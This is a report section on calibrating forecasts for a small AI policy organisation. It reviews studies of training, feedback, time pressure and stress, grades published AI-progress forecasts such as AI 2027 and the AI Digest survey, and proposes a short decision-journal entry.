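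Training also improved accuracy. Over the tournament's four seasons, trained forecasters who worked alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. A 10% improvement would take Fernhill's score from 0.285 to about 0.257, still slightly worse than always saying 50%. In the last season, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used for each forecast, and they tended to be more accurate when they had compared the event with similar past ones. They chose when to make these comparisons, so part of the difference may be because they made them on easier questions.

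By contrast, forecasters in their third season of the tournament were about as well calibrated as those in their first, even though they had received scores throughout. People who update their forecasts often and follow the news closely may well become more accurate, though.

Every group remained somewhat overconfident, particularly near certainty. When forecasters said 95%, they were right 90% of the time, but when they said 100%, they were right only 84% of the time. These extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Anyone who feels certain about an event two years away should therefore be especially reluctant to write 99%.

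The experiment cannot show what scoring did, because everybody received scores. Scoring may have mattered, since overconfidence averaged about 9 points in earlier studies, most of them in laboratories, but only about 4 among the tournament's untrained solo forecasters. Those forecasters were also unusually well educated and keen, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain exactly why the group did so well. Calibration was good from the beginning, whereas it should have started out poor and improved with experience if feedback had been the main reason. Perhaps people think more carefully once they know they will be scored. If so, a journal could help from the first entry, provided the writer believes the review will happen.

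### From frequent forecasts to rare decisions

Fernhill's situation differs from all of these studies in how much feedback people got and how soon.

| | Predictions per person | Wait for results |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and Opel | 100 before any feedback | Minutes |
| Benson and Önkal | 55 in each of four sessions | Until the next session |
| Moore and colleagues | 65 questions on average | About four months on average |
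| Boutros and colleagues | Between 1 and more than 40 | One year |
| Fernhill | About 20 by the end of 2029 | Three months to two years |

At Fernhill's pace, settling 65 predictions would take almost ten years. By then the staff, Congress and AI would all have changed, and the early results might be weak evidence of the team's current judgement.

Whether practising on smaller questions that settle quickly helps with large decisions depends on where overconfidence comes from. If a director writes "90%" whenever she feels a certain degree of confidence, and those predictions come true only 75% of the time whatever the subject, she could discover and correct the habit by forecasting almost anything. But if she is overconfident mainly about her own plans, a good record on foreign elections will not help her and may falsely reassure her.

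There is some evidence that overconfidence is a general habit. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives whose forecast ranges for the stock market were too narrow made similar errors about their own firms' prospects. The tournament's training also worked across questions on many subjects. Neither finding shows that correcting someone's forecasts about one subject corrects her forecasts about another. Moore and colleagues note that the benefits of earlier laboratory training faded and carried over only partly to new tasks.

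Overconfidence also varies greatly with the kind of forecast. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book were overconfident by about 12 points on average, but by only about 3 points on short-term forecasts outside their own fields and by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts within them. AI safety strategists mostly make long-term forecasts within their own field. If they practise on short-term questions about other subjects, they may see little overconfidence to correct.

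The correction a forecaster needs also depends on how hard the questions are. In the art experiment, students were initially about 18 points too confident on hard slides but only 4 or 5 points too confident on easy ones. The calibration graph led them to lower their confidence by similar amounts on both, so they remained overconfident on the hard slides and became slightly underconfident on the easy ones. A strategist who works out her correction from easy questions will correct too little on hard ones, so her practice questions should be about as uncertain as the decisions they prepare her for. IARPA followed a similar principle when it left out questions about events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

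Fernhill could get much faster feedback by forecasting past decisions. It could pay an outsider to collect 100 technology bills that small organisations had helped to draft, including those that failed, and to remove the names and results. Staff would estimate each bill's chance of getting a committee vote and see their scores the same afternoon. Medicine offers a loose precedent. *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, an article by the healthcare consultancy Nordic, describes a study in which doctors who practised on simulated cases then missed fewer seriously injured patients who needed specialist care, without referring too many who didn't. This account is second-hand and concerns the quality of decisions, not confidence, but it suggests that people can prepare for rare, high-stakes choices without waiting for real ones.

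Old bills would also give Fernhill a base rate. If 12 of the 100 got a vote, the staff would need a good reason to give their own bill a 40% chance. But they might recognise some of the bills, and Congress may treat AI differently from earlier technologies. The exercise also wouldn't show how they judge a bill they badly want to pass. The tournament's forecasters had nothing to gain from a particular answer, and their teammates were strangers with no other reason to get along. The jobs of Fernhill's staff depend on the plan, and they will have to keep working together after they disagree about it.

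The prediction behind the director's decision, that AI will be able to replace the best researchers by December 2028, has no such collection of past cases because the event would be the first of its kind. The closest substitute for practice is studying narrower forecasts about AI whose results are already known.

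## How forecasts about AI have been graded

Several people who argue that AI is an urgent danger have published forecasts about it and later graded them. Their records are the most direct evidence on whether people who hold this view tend to be overconfident about timelines, though nearly all of the results come from 2025 and 2026.

### Measuring the pace of a scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI from 2025 through 2027. In the story, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and is far more capable than any human by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared 15 of the story's numerical predictions with what happened in 2025.

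They graded these by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, rather than marking them true or false. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule. If the story has a company doubling its revenue in six months and the company takes twelve, the pace is 0.5. Overall, they put the pace at about 0.65.

That figure depends on the choice of average. The mean of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group the predictions by subject and then average the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average gives nearly half the weight to computing power, which was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions and had mostly grown as predicted.

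Suppose, for illustration, that the seven predictions about computing power each have a pace of 1, and that the other eight, two on each of four subjects, each have a pace of 0.5. The average of all fifteen predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%. Giving each of the five subjects equal weight lowers the average to (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%.

Grouping makes sense here because the forecasters were mainly unsure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. They also chose a less flattering result than that of *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's check from the autumn of 2025, which had put events only about a month behind the story.

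Some of the separate scores needed judgement too. One was for the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of programming task, in hours of human work, that AI can complete with a given success rate. It grew at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published curve, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a curve that their model had actually produced, the ratio was 1.04.

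Another score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, the forecast's starting point. It did so after METR ran a randomised trial, published after *AI 2027*, in which programmers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. The group decided that AI had only reached the level first assumed for early 2025 by the end of that year.

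In the story, the takeover of programming comes about 21 months after the story's publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65), which puts it in late 2027. The same calculation puts the end of the story in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising their estimate of the pace to about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. The update used new data but also dropped some old predictions, including one of the worst misses. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best model scored 74.5%. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating how fast AI is moving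 now, but it is a mistake when judging how good the forecast was.

The pace also leaves out predictions without numbers. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this. The story also puts the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while in early 2026 the group thought the lead was at most two months. Errors like these matter more to a strategist than missing a test score by a few points, because a plan to slow AI down depends on how many companies and governments have to agree.

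None of this shows that the group was overconfident in 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. Lifland's median for AI that could outperform human programmers was 2030.

### Forecasts that grew longer, then shorter

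The group also publishes forecasts with probabilities. One is for the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, then sharply earlier in 2026. These are the dates by which two of the forecasters thought it 50% likely to arrive:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
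|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the move in spring. New models had kept to the faster recent trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He therefore changed both his estimate of how fast AI was improving and the level he thought it had to reach, but only the change in speed rests on a measurement.

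Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, changed direction in the same way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he moved away from very short timelines. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be much faster.

By August the AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, and they gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues said this agreement made them somewhat more confident, but admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

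Less than three months later, a report from METR surprised them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. METR combined many test results into one score and found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current increase, and stressed how uncertain this was.

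Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In August Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason the group moved to its November forecast of 2027.

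An outcome with a probability below 4% under a model counts against the model, but it is only weak evidence about the forecasters. The model makes many predictions, and the forecasters singled this one out because it had failed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that their personal forecasts also draw on judgement, so Kokotajlo himself might have given a higher probability. The outcome is also an estimate. If progress is only 1.5 times as fast and AI caused half of the increase, the figure falls from 1.7 to 1.25.

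Since August, these forecasts have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause, which would make its forecasts impossible to grade.

### Abilities, money and public concern

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, avoided some of these difficulties in a survey by fixing its questions in advance and counting everyone's answers. Around the end of 2024, it asked 421 people what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents are therefore a fair sample of people who think AI is urgent, or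 at least of those who read the AI Digest.

For seven of the questions, some people also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
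| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for the ability tests were mostly good, except for Cybench. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made after it were somewhat above.

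Other forecasters did worse on mathematics. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel, where he was more optimistic about AI than most members, and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best model scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

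The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 settled questions from a tournament on existential risk. It reports that AI models did much better on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading than participants had expected. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, while AI experts came closer.

Almost all the forecasts of AI revenue were too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated it by nearly a factor of two. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, predicted $17 billion. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion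 a year by December, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected, since his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

Public concern about AI is the only thing these forecasters overestimated. The survey's respondents expected the share of people naming AI as the country's most important problem to rise to 2%, about three times the real figure. Cotra's forecast was also too high. Lifland and colleagues call public attention their biggest error in *AI 2027*, but they wonder whether they chose a bad measure, because AI seemed to them to be a much bigger public issue than a year earlier. The measure counts only each person's top concern, so it leaves out someone who worries a lot about AI but slightly more about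 prices.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for those three answers is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nobody could settle a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI abolished the category.

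### Ten predictions scored before their deadline

In January 2026 Cotra listed ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She was about 80% sure that AI would be able to do each of the first five by the end of the year, and about 20% sure of each of the other five. In August she posted her verdicts so far (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Subject | Task she rated 80% likely | August verdict | Task she rated 20% likely | August verdict |
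|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not yet |
| Organising | Run a child's birthday party | Unclear | Run a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent game, such as a ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
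| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last verdict is ambiguous because AI had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered AI to have beaten the prediction in spirit. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

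The table supports this less clearly than it seems to. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening within eleven and a half months, and its chance of happening is the same each month until it does. The chance that it happens within the first seven months is then 1 − 0.2^(7/11.5), or 62%. So about three of the five likely tasks should have been done by August, and two or three were. The same calculation gives 13% for each of the five harder tasks, one of which was arguably done. Cotra can reply that AI improves all year, so most successes should come late. That is fair, but ten predictions in five related pairs are too few to settle the question.

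Scoring early also favours the conclusion that AI is progressing fast, because a task that AI has done counts at once, while one it has not done stays open until 31 December. Cotra points out another bias in her choice of tasks, which were easy to specify and so of a kind AI tends to be better at. Her clearest miss was her January forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which already looked too low by early March.

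### Alarm, caution or too much certainty

Sorted by subject, the errors do not all point the same way.

| Subject | Expected too much, too soon | Expected too little, too late |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey on software faults; Cotra on most tests in 2025 | The survey on computer security; Todd, AI researchers and superforecasters on mathematics |
| Revenue | Possibly Todd for 2026 | The survey, Cotra, superforecasters and *AI 2027* |
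| AI speeding up AI research | *AI 2027* for 2025 | The AI Futures Project's model in August 2026, if METR is right |
| Public and political reaction | *AI 2027*, the survey and Cotra on public concern; *AI 2027* on China | The survey on OpenAI's rating for weapons |

Someone who thinks people have been more alarmed than events justify can cite the last row and the November forecasts. Tadepalli first wrote an explanation that largely supported METR's report, then changed his mind. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. He also doubts some estimates of AI's contribution because they rely on staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times as fast.

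Tadepalli tests such claims by working out what they imply. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, and only about 1.1 times for overall progress. If Anthropic's speed-up is closer to these figures than to 7, the event given such a low probability by the August model has not happened, and the forecasters were wrong to change their forecasts so much in November. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

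The opposite argument is that even worried people have been too cautious in their forecasts. They underestimated revenue two years running. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts were clear misses, and both were much too slow. He explains that he could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. An older model of Cotra's also predicted progress that was too slow. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of the model, which found that she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees the November forecasts as people belatedly accepting what AI companies had been telling them for months. But he puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and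 worries that some people are now overreacting.

A third possibility is overprecision in both directions. Only 58% of the survey's 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, and the AI Futures Project became more confident in August, shortly before its biggest surprise. But across all seven of the survey's questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%, compared with 36% for the finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market. Most respondents gave no usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Revising a forecast several times doesn't prove overprecision, since forecasts should change with new evidence. Kokotajlo's August range for the automated coder already included most of 2027.

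The evidence suggests that forecasters were too cautious about AI abilities and revenue in 2025 and 2026. This describes superforecasters and AI researchers in general better than it describes the people who were most worried. Forecasters also expected a stronger public reaction than occurred. The table overstates the number of separate errors, because several forecasters mispredicted the same surge in revenue and the same opinion poll. In contrast, the older *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress, and accuracy only slightly better than chance.

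The survey includes one direct comparison between people with shorter and longer timelines. Those who expected AI to outperform all human workers by 2030 scored −0.014 on average on the five tests of ability, and the others scored 0.059, where higher is better. The gap could easily be due to chance. People who expected powerful AI soon were not noticeably worse at predicting the next year of progress. They may still be overconfident about 2030, but nobody can check that yet.

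### How the choice of predictions shapes a scorecard

People are more likely to publish a scorecard if it makes them look good or supports something they already argue. Todd reviewed an article in which he had said there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and found that he had been too cautious. If AI had stalled, he might still have published a review, but many others in his position would not have. The AI Futures Project deserves more credit for publishing a result that suggested its best-known work had overestimated the pace of progress.

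People who collect others' predictions can produce almost any result by choosing which ones to include. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, one succeeded and four failed. All four failures were claims that AI would do something sooner than it did, such as making radiologists obsolete. Predictions usually become loud by being extreme, so one would expect this result even if typical forecasts were too cautious. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes further and lists only predictions that have failed or are still open.

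Forecasts also look better or worse depending on when someone grades them. In February 2026, AI progress seemed to be well behind the scenario in *AI 2027*. By November, its forecasters thought that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in the scenario.

### Predictions about whether a strategy will work

These scorecards cover forecasts about what AI can do, what it earns and how the world responds. They include no forecasts by AI safety organisations about whether their own campaigns, research agendas or pushes for a law would succeed, the kind Fernhill made when it gave its bill a 40% chance of being introduced.

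Open Philanthropy's forecasts include some about AI safety grants, but its published calibration table doesn't separate them from forecasts about other causes. Some graders check the assumptions behind a strategy. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and drew conclusions about national security. Of eight major predictions, the grader judged three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available AI models would fade away, and the grader thinks this error weakens the essay's geopolitical argument. The grader also listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict, a practice any organisation could copy.

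Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo, in his 2021 story, expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not come. An organisation that had planned around those two predictions would have prepared too late for export controls and spent money on the wrong threat.

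Organisations have understandable reasons not to publish forecasts about their own strategy. A campaign that announces a 20% chance of success gives its opponents something to quote and may discourage its supporters. Research on making AI safe is also hard to grade because, as another comment on the *AI 2027* grading points out, nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes wrong. Organisations may well keep private records. They could give each prediction to an outsider on the day they make it and publish it once the vote or project is over.

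Without such records, a strategist who scores well on AI progress can gain authority she hasn't earned on other questions. She might predict every test result correctly and still misjudge Congress. The errors on public concern are especially worrying because many campaigns need the public to care. The AI Futures Project could test its judgement of politics and public opinion with the methods it already uses. When it calls for a pause, it could publish its estimate of the chance that at least two leading companies will stop training new models for a month by the middle of 2027, and of how much later powerful AI would arrive if they did. Anyone could grade the first estimate, though the second would remain a judgement.

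## Keeping a journal when time is short

People who think AI may replace human researchers in 2027 have reason to hurry. Experiments give only patchy support to the idea that hurry and fear also make them overconfident.

### Time pressure and confidence

Time pressure makes a person more overconfident only if it lowers her accuracy more than her confidence, and often it doesn't. In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) had 97 nurses and nursing students assess 25 simulated patients in a mock hospital room. The participants read signs such as blood pressure, judged whether each patient was at risk of a crisis such as cardiac arrest, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For about half of the patients, they had only 20 seconds each.

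The time limit changed neither the nurses' accuracy nor their average confidence. It made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones. If anything, that should have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, because they tended to be underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on difficult ones. But the hurried and unhurried cases involved different patients, so a difference between the two sets could have hidden an effect of the time limit.

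In other experiments, time pressure lowered confidence. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) reports an experiment with Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles. Compared with no time limit, a ten-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69 standard deviations. People seemed to realise that hurrying made them less accurate. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), people answering clinical questions were 46% more confident under low time pressure than under high time pressure.

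In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition* (2026), time pressure cut the success rate on a test from 73.8% to 67.9%. Confidence did not change significantly, though the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. Everyone was already overconfident without time pressure, so the pressure may have made their overconfidence worse.

Time pressure can improve a group's forecasts. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2026) had 186 people in groups of six repeatedly forecast the price of an asset, which a computer set largely from their own forecasts. With 25 seconds for each forecast, people projected recent trends forward, and prices swung far above what the asset was worth. With six seconds, they mostly relied on the last price, and the bubbles in the first 50 rounds were much smaller. People who forecast AI progress also extrapolate the same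 trends as one another, but their expectations alone will not make AI arrive sooner. Anufriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which time pressure worsened people's forecasts of numbers they could not influence.

These time limits all lasted seconds or minutes. A strategist who has two weeks to choose a plan and a year to carry it out is under a different kind of pressure, so the results may not apply.

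### Fear, stress and lost sleep

Fear can make people better at accepting bad news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay. Everyone estimated their own risk of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary, then saw the average risk for similar people and estimated again. The calm group learned more from good news than from bad, while the frightened group learned about equally from both. Among 28 firefighters on duty in Colorado, the more anxious ones also gave more weight to bad news.

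A frightened director might therefore be quicker to admit that her bill is failing, and quicker to accept evidence that AI will arrive soon, which is an improvement if that evidence is good. But the groups were small, and the speech was unrelated to the misfortunes, whereas a strategist is estimating the thing she fears.

Stress may harm resolution more than calibration. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, measured students' hormonal reactions to a stressful test, and a year later had 27 of them make hundreds of difficult visual judgements. Strong reactors were no more overconfident than the others. But if you picked one of their right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, they had been more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 78% for weak reactors and 50% by chance.

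Reyes and colleagues did not assign anyone to be stressed, so their groups may have differed in other ways. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020) reports an experiment in which 46 men took either a stress hormone or a placebo. The hormone made them worse at judging their own answers, though they performed just as well and did not feel stressed. In *Hot metacognition* (2024), Smith, Bisby and colleagues tested 27 volunteers before and after a session of ice water and mental arithmetic. They found no overall change, but the volunteers who felt the most stress judged their own memory less well.

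If strategists react the same way, a stressed team needs help telling its good judgements from its bad ones. A colleague who has been away from the crisis, for example, could provide it. The team should not simply lower all its probabilities, because its average confidence may be about right.

Losing a night's sleep seems to have little effect on how well people judge their own performance. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) kept half of 182 people awake for a night, then asked everyone how well they had done on several mental tests. Sleepless people correctly placed themselves in the top or bottom half 55% of the time, and rested people 59%. Both groups were close to the 50% expected from guessing, which is a reason for even well-rested people to keep records.

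Fernhill's entries record the writer's state of mind, so it can compare its rushed and calm decisions, but it should not expect a quick answer. Suppose it makes 25 predictions at 90% confidence in each state, and six rushed ones and two calm ones fail. If haste made no difference, at least six of the eight failures would still be among the rushed predictions about 12% of the time.

### What AI safety writers say about urgency

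Writers in the field mostly argue about urgency from experience. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* describes how thinking about AI's abilities every day can make someone more scared and more convinced that doom is near and almost certain. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a campaigner for a pause in AI development suspects that many people repeat a three-year timeline as a mantra, telling themselves they only need to keep going until then. A forecast that helps someone cope will be hard to give up when the evidence changes.

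Repetition can also make a claim seem truer. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann expected time pressure to strengthen this effect, but it did not in the three experiments they report in *Judging fast and slow*.

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it. Skipping sleep may make sense for five hours but not for a year. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what her extra work will achieve. Salamon thinks nobody knows so clearly what to do about AI risk, so people should protect their general abilities, including calibration and honesty, even if time is short. She also grants that an emergency can make people more alert and help them drop habits that no longer make sense. Some AI safety researchers add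 that a near deadline makes it easier to think concretely.

One reader of Salamon's post admitted to being drawn to situations in which every move is forced, because the trade-offs are then easy. A journal writer can check for this by trying to name a second option. If she can't, the decision may really be forced, or she may have stopped looking.

### Getting results before they are useless

Someone who expects decisive events within 18 months will learn nothing in time from two-year forecasts. She can still learn from shorter ones. This is how many predictions would settle if she made five a month:

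| Wait for each result | Settled after 9 months | Settled after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 85 |
| 3 months | 30 | 75 |
| 6 months | 15 | 60 |
| 12 months | 0 | 30 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 |

In the three-month row, she might make 25 of the 75 predictions at 90% and find that only 19 of those 25 came true. By the binomial check explained earlier, someone whose 90% predictions were accurate would do that badly only about 3% of the time. So she could find serious overconfidence within 18 months, though only near the end. After nine months she might have ten results at 90%, and seven or eight coming true would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

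When early results look poor and time is short, a forecaster can make a small correction without waiting for proof, because it will do little harm to her score if it turns out to be unnecessary. Writing 85% when 90% is right adds only 0.0025 to her expected Brier score for that prediction, while writing 90% when 76% is right adds about 0.02, roughly eight times as much.

The predictions should cover different things, because 25 whose outcomes share a cause may be only as informative as a few independent ones. At Fernhill, good three-month questions might be whether an office will reply to a draft, whether a named model will pass a test, and whether a funder will renew a grant.

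A good record on such questions may not carry over to longer forecasts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in data from two forecasting websites that people tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve as yes, and that this bias seemed to grow with the time until the answer. A strategist could be well calibrated about next quarter and still overestimate how much will happen in the next two years.

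### A five-minute entry

The full template takes too long for a decision that someone must make this afternoon. Suppose that on 12 May 2027 a larger group asks Fernhill to sign an open letter calling for an immediate pause in AI development, and wants an answer by six o'clock. The director could write this:

| Field | Seconds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time and decision | 40 | 12 May 2027, 4.10 pm. We will sign the pause letter today. |
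| Best option rejected | 40 | Decline, and publish our own statement next week. Fewer people would read it. |
| Assumption that matters most | 40 | The four offices that have our draft bill will not hold the letter against us. |
| Two predictions | 120 | By 12 August, at least one of the four offices tells us the letter is a problem: 20%. By 12 June, at least one new office contacts us and mentions the letter: 35%. Our email and call log will settle both. |
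| Review | 50 | 13 August, or within two days if any office complains. |
| State of mind | 10 | Rushed: yes. Frightened: no. Tired: yes. |

Even in a short entry, the director records the decision and the time, because without them nobody can tell what she chose or what she knew. She includes the rejected option so that she won't later feel the move was forced. She lists only the assumption most likely to make the decision fail, and gives each prediction a deadline soon enough for her to learn from the result. She also notes her state of mind, which takes ten seconds and is impossible to reconstruct later.

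When time is short, the journal keeper leaves out the full range of outcomes, the minor alternatives and the team discussion. Each colleague can still send her a probability by private message before seeing hers. If her rule for deciding whether the prediction came true is too loose, she should tighten it in a dated note the next day, before any news arrives.

### A forecast published in a hurry

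The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 is an example of a hurried choice worth recording. Lifland and colleagues rushed it out because the topic was urgent, and thought it "very unlikely" that any modelling errors would undermine their main conclusions. They moved their forecast dates before they could explain why their earlier model had failed, called their analysis of that failure highly preliminary, and asked readers for corrections.

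That may have been the right decision. They were calling for companies to pause or slow down, and a late warning is less useful. Readers might also find mistakes faster than a few private reviewers would. But the end of 2027 was almost 60 weeks away, so a week of outside checking would have taken less than 2% of the time left.

A five-minute entry would have listed that week of checking as the rejected option and replaced "very unlikely" with a number. For example (these figures are invented), the forecasters could have given a 60% chance that they would accept at least one correction within a month, and a 5% chance that corrections would move any author's median date by more than three months before February. They would need a rule for separating corrections from new evidence, since a forecast can change for either reason. They could learn little from one result about whether to publish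 so fast again, but the group issues several updates a year and could build up a record.

### Triggers for an early review

An early-review trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that brings a review forward. Without one, an organisation that planned around the group's August dates might not have reconsidered its plan until the next annual review.

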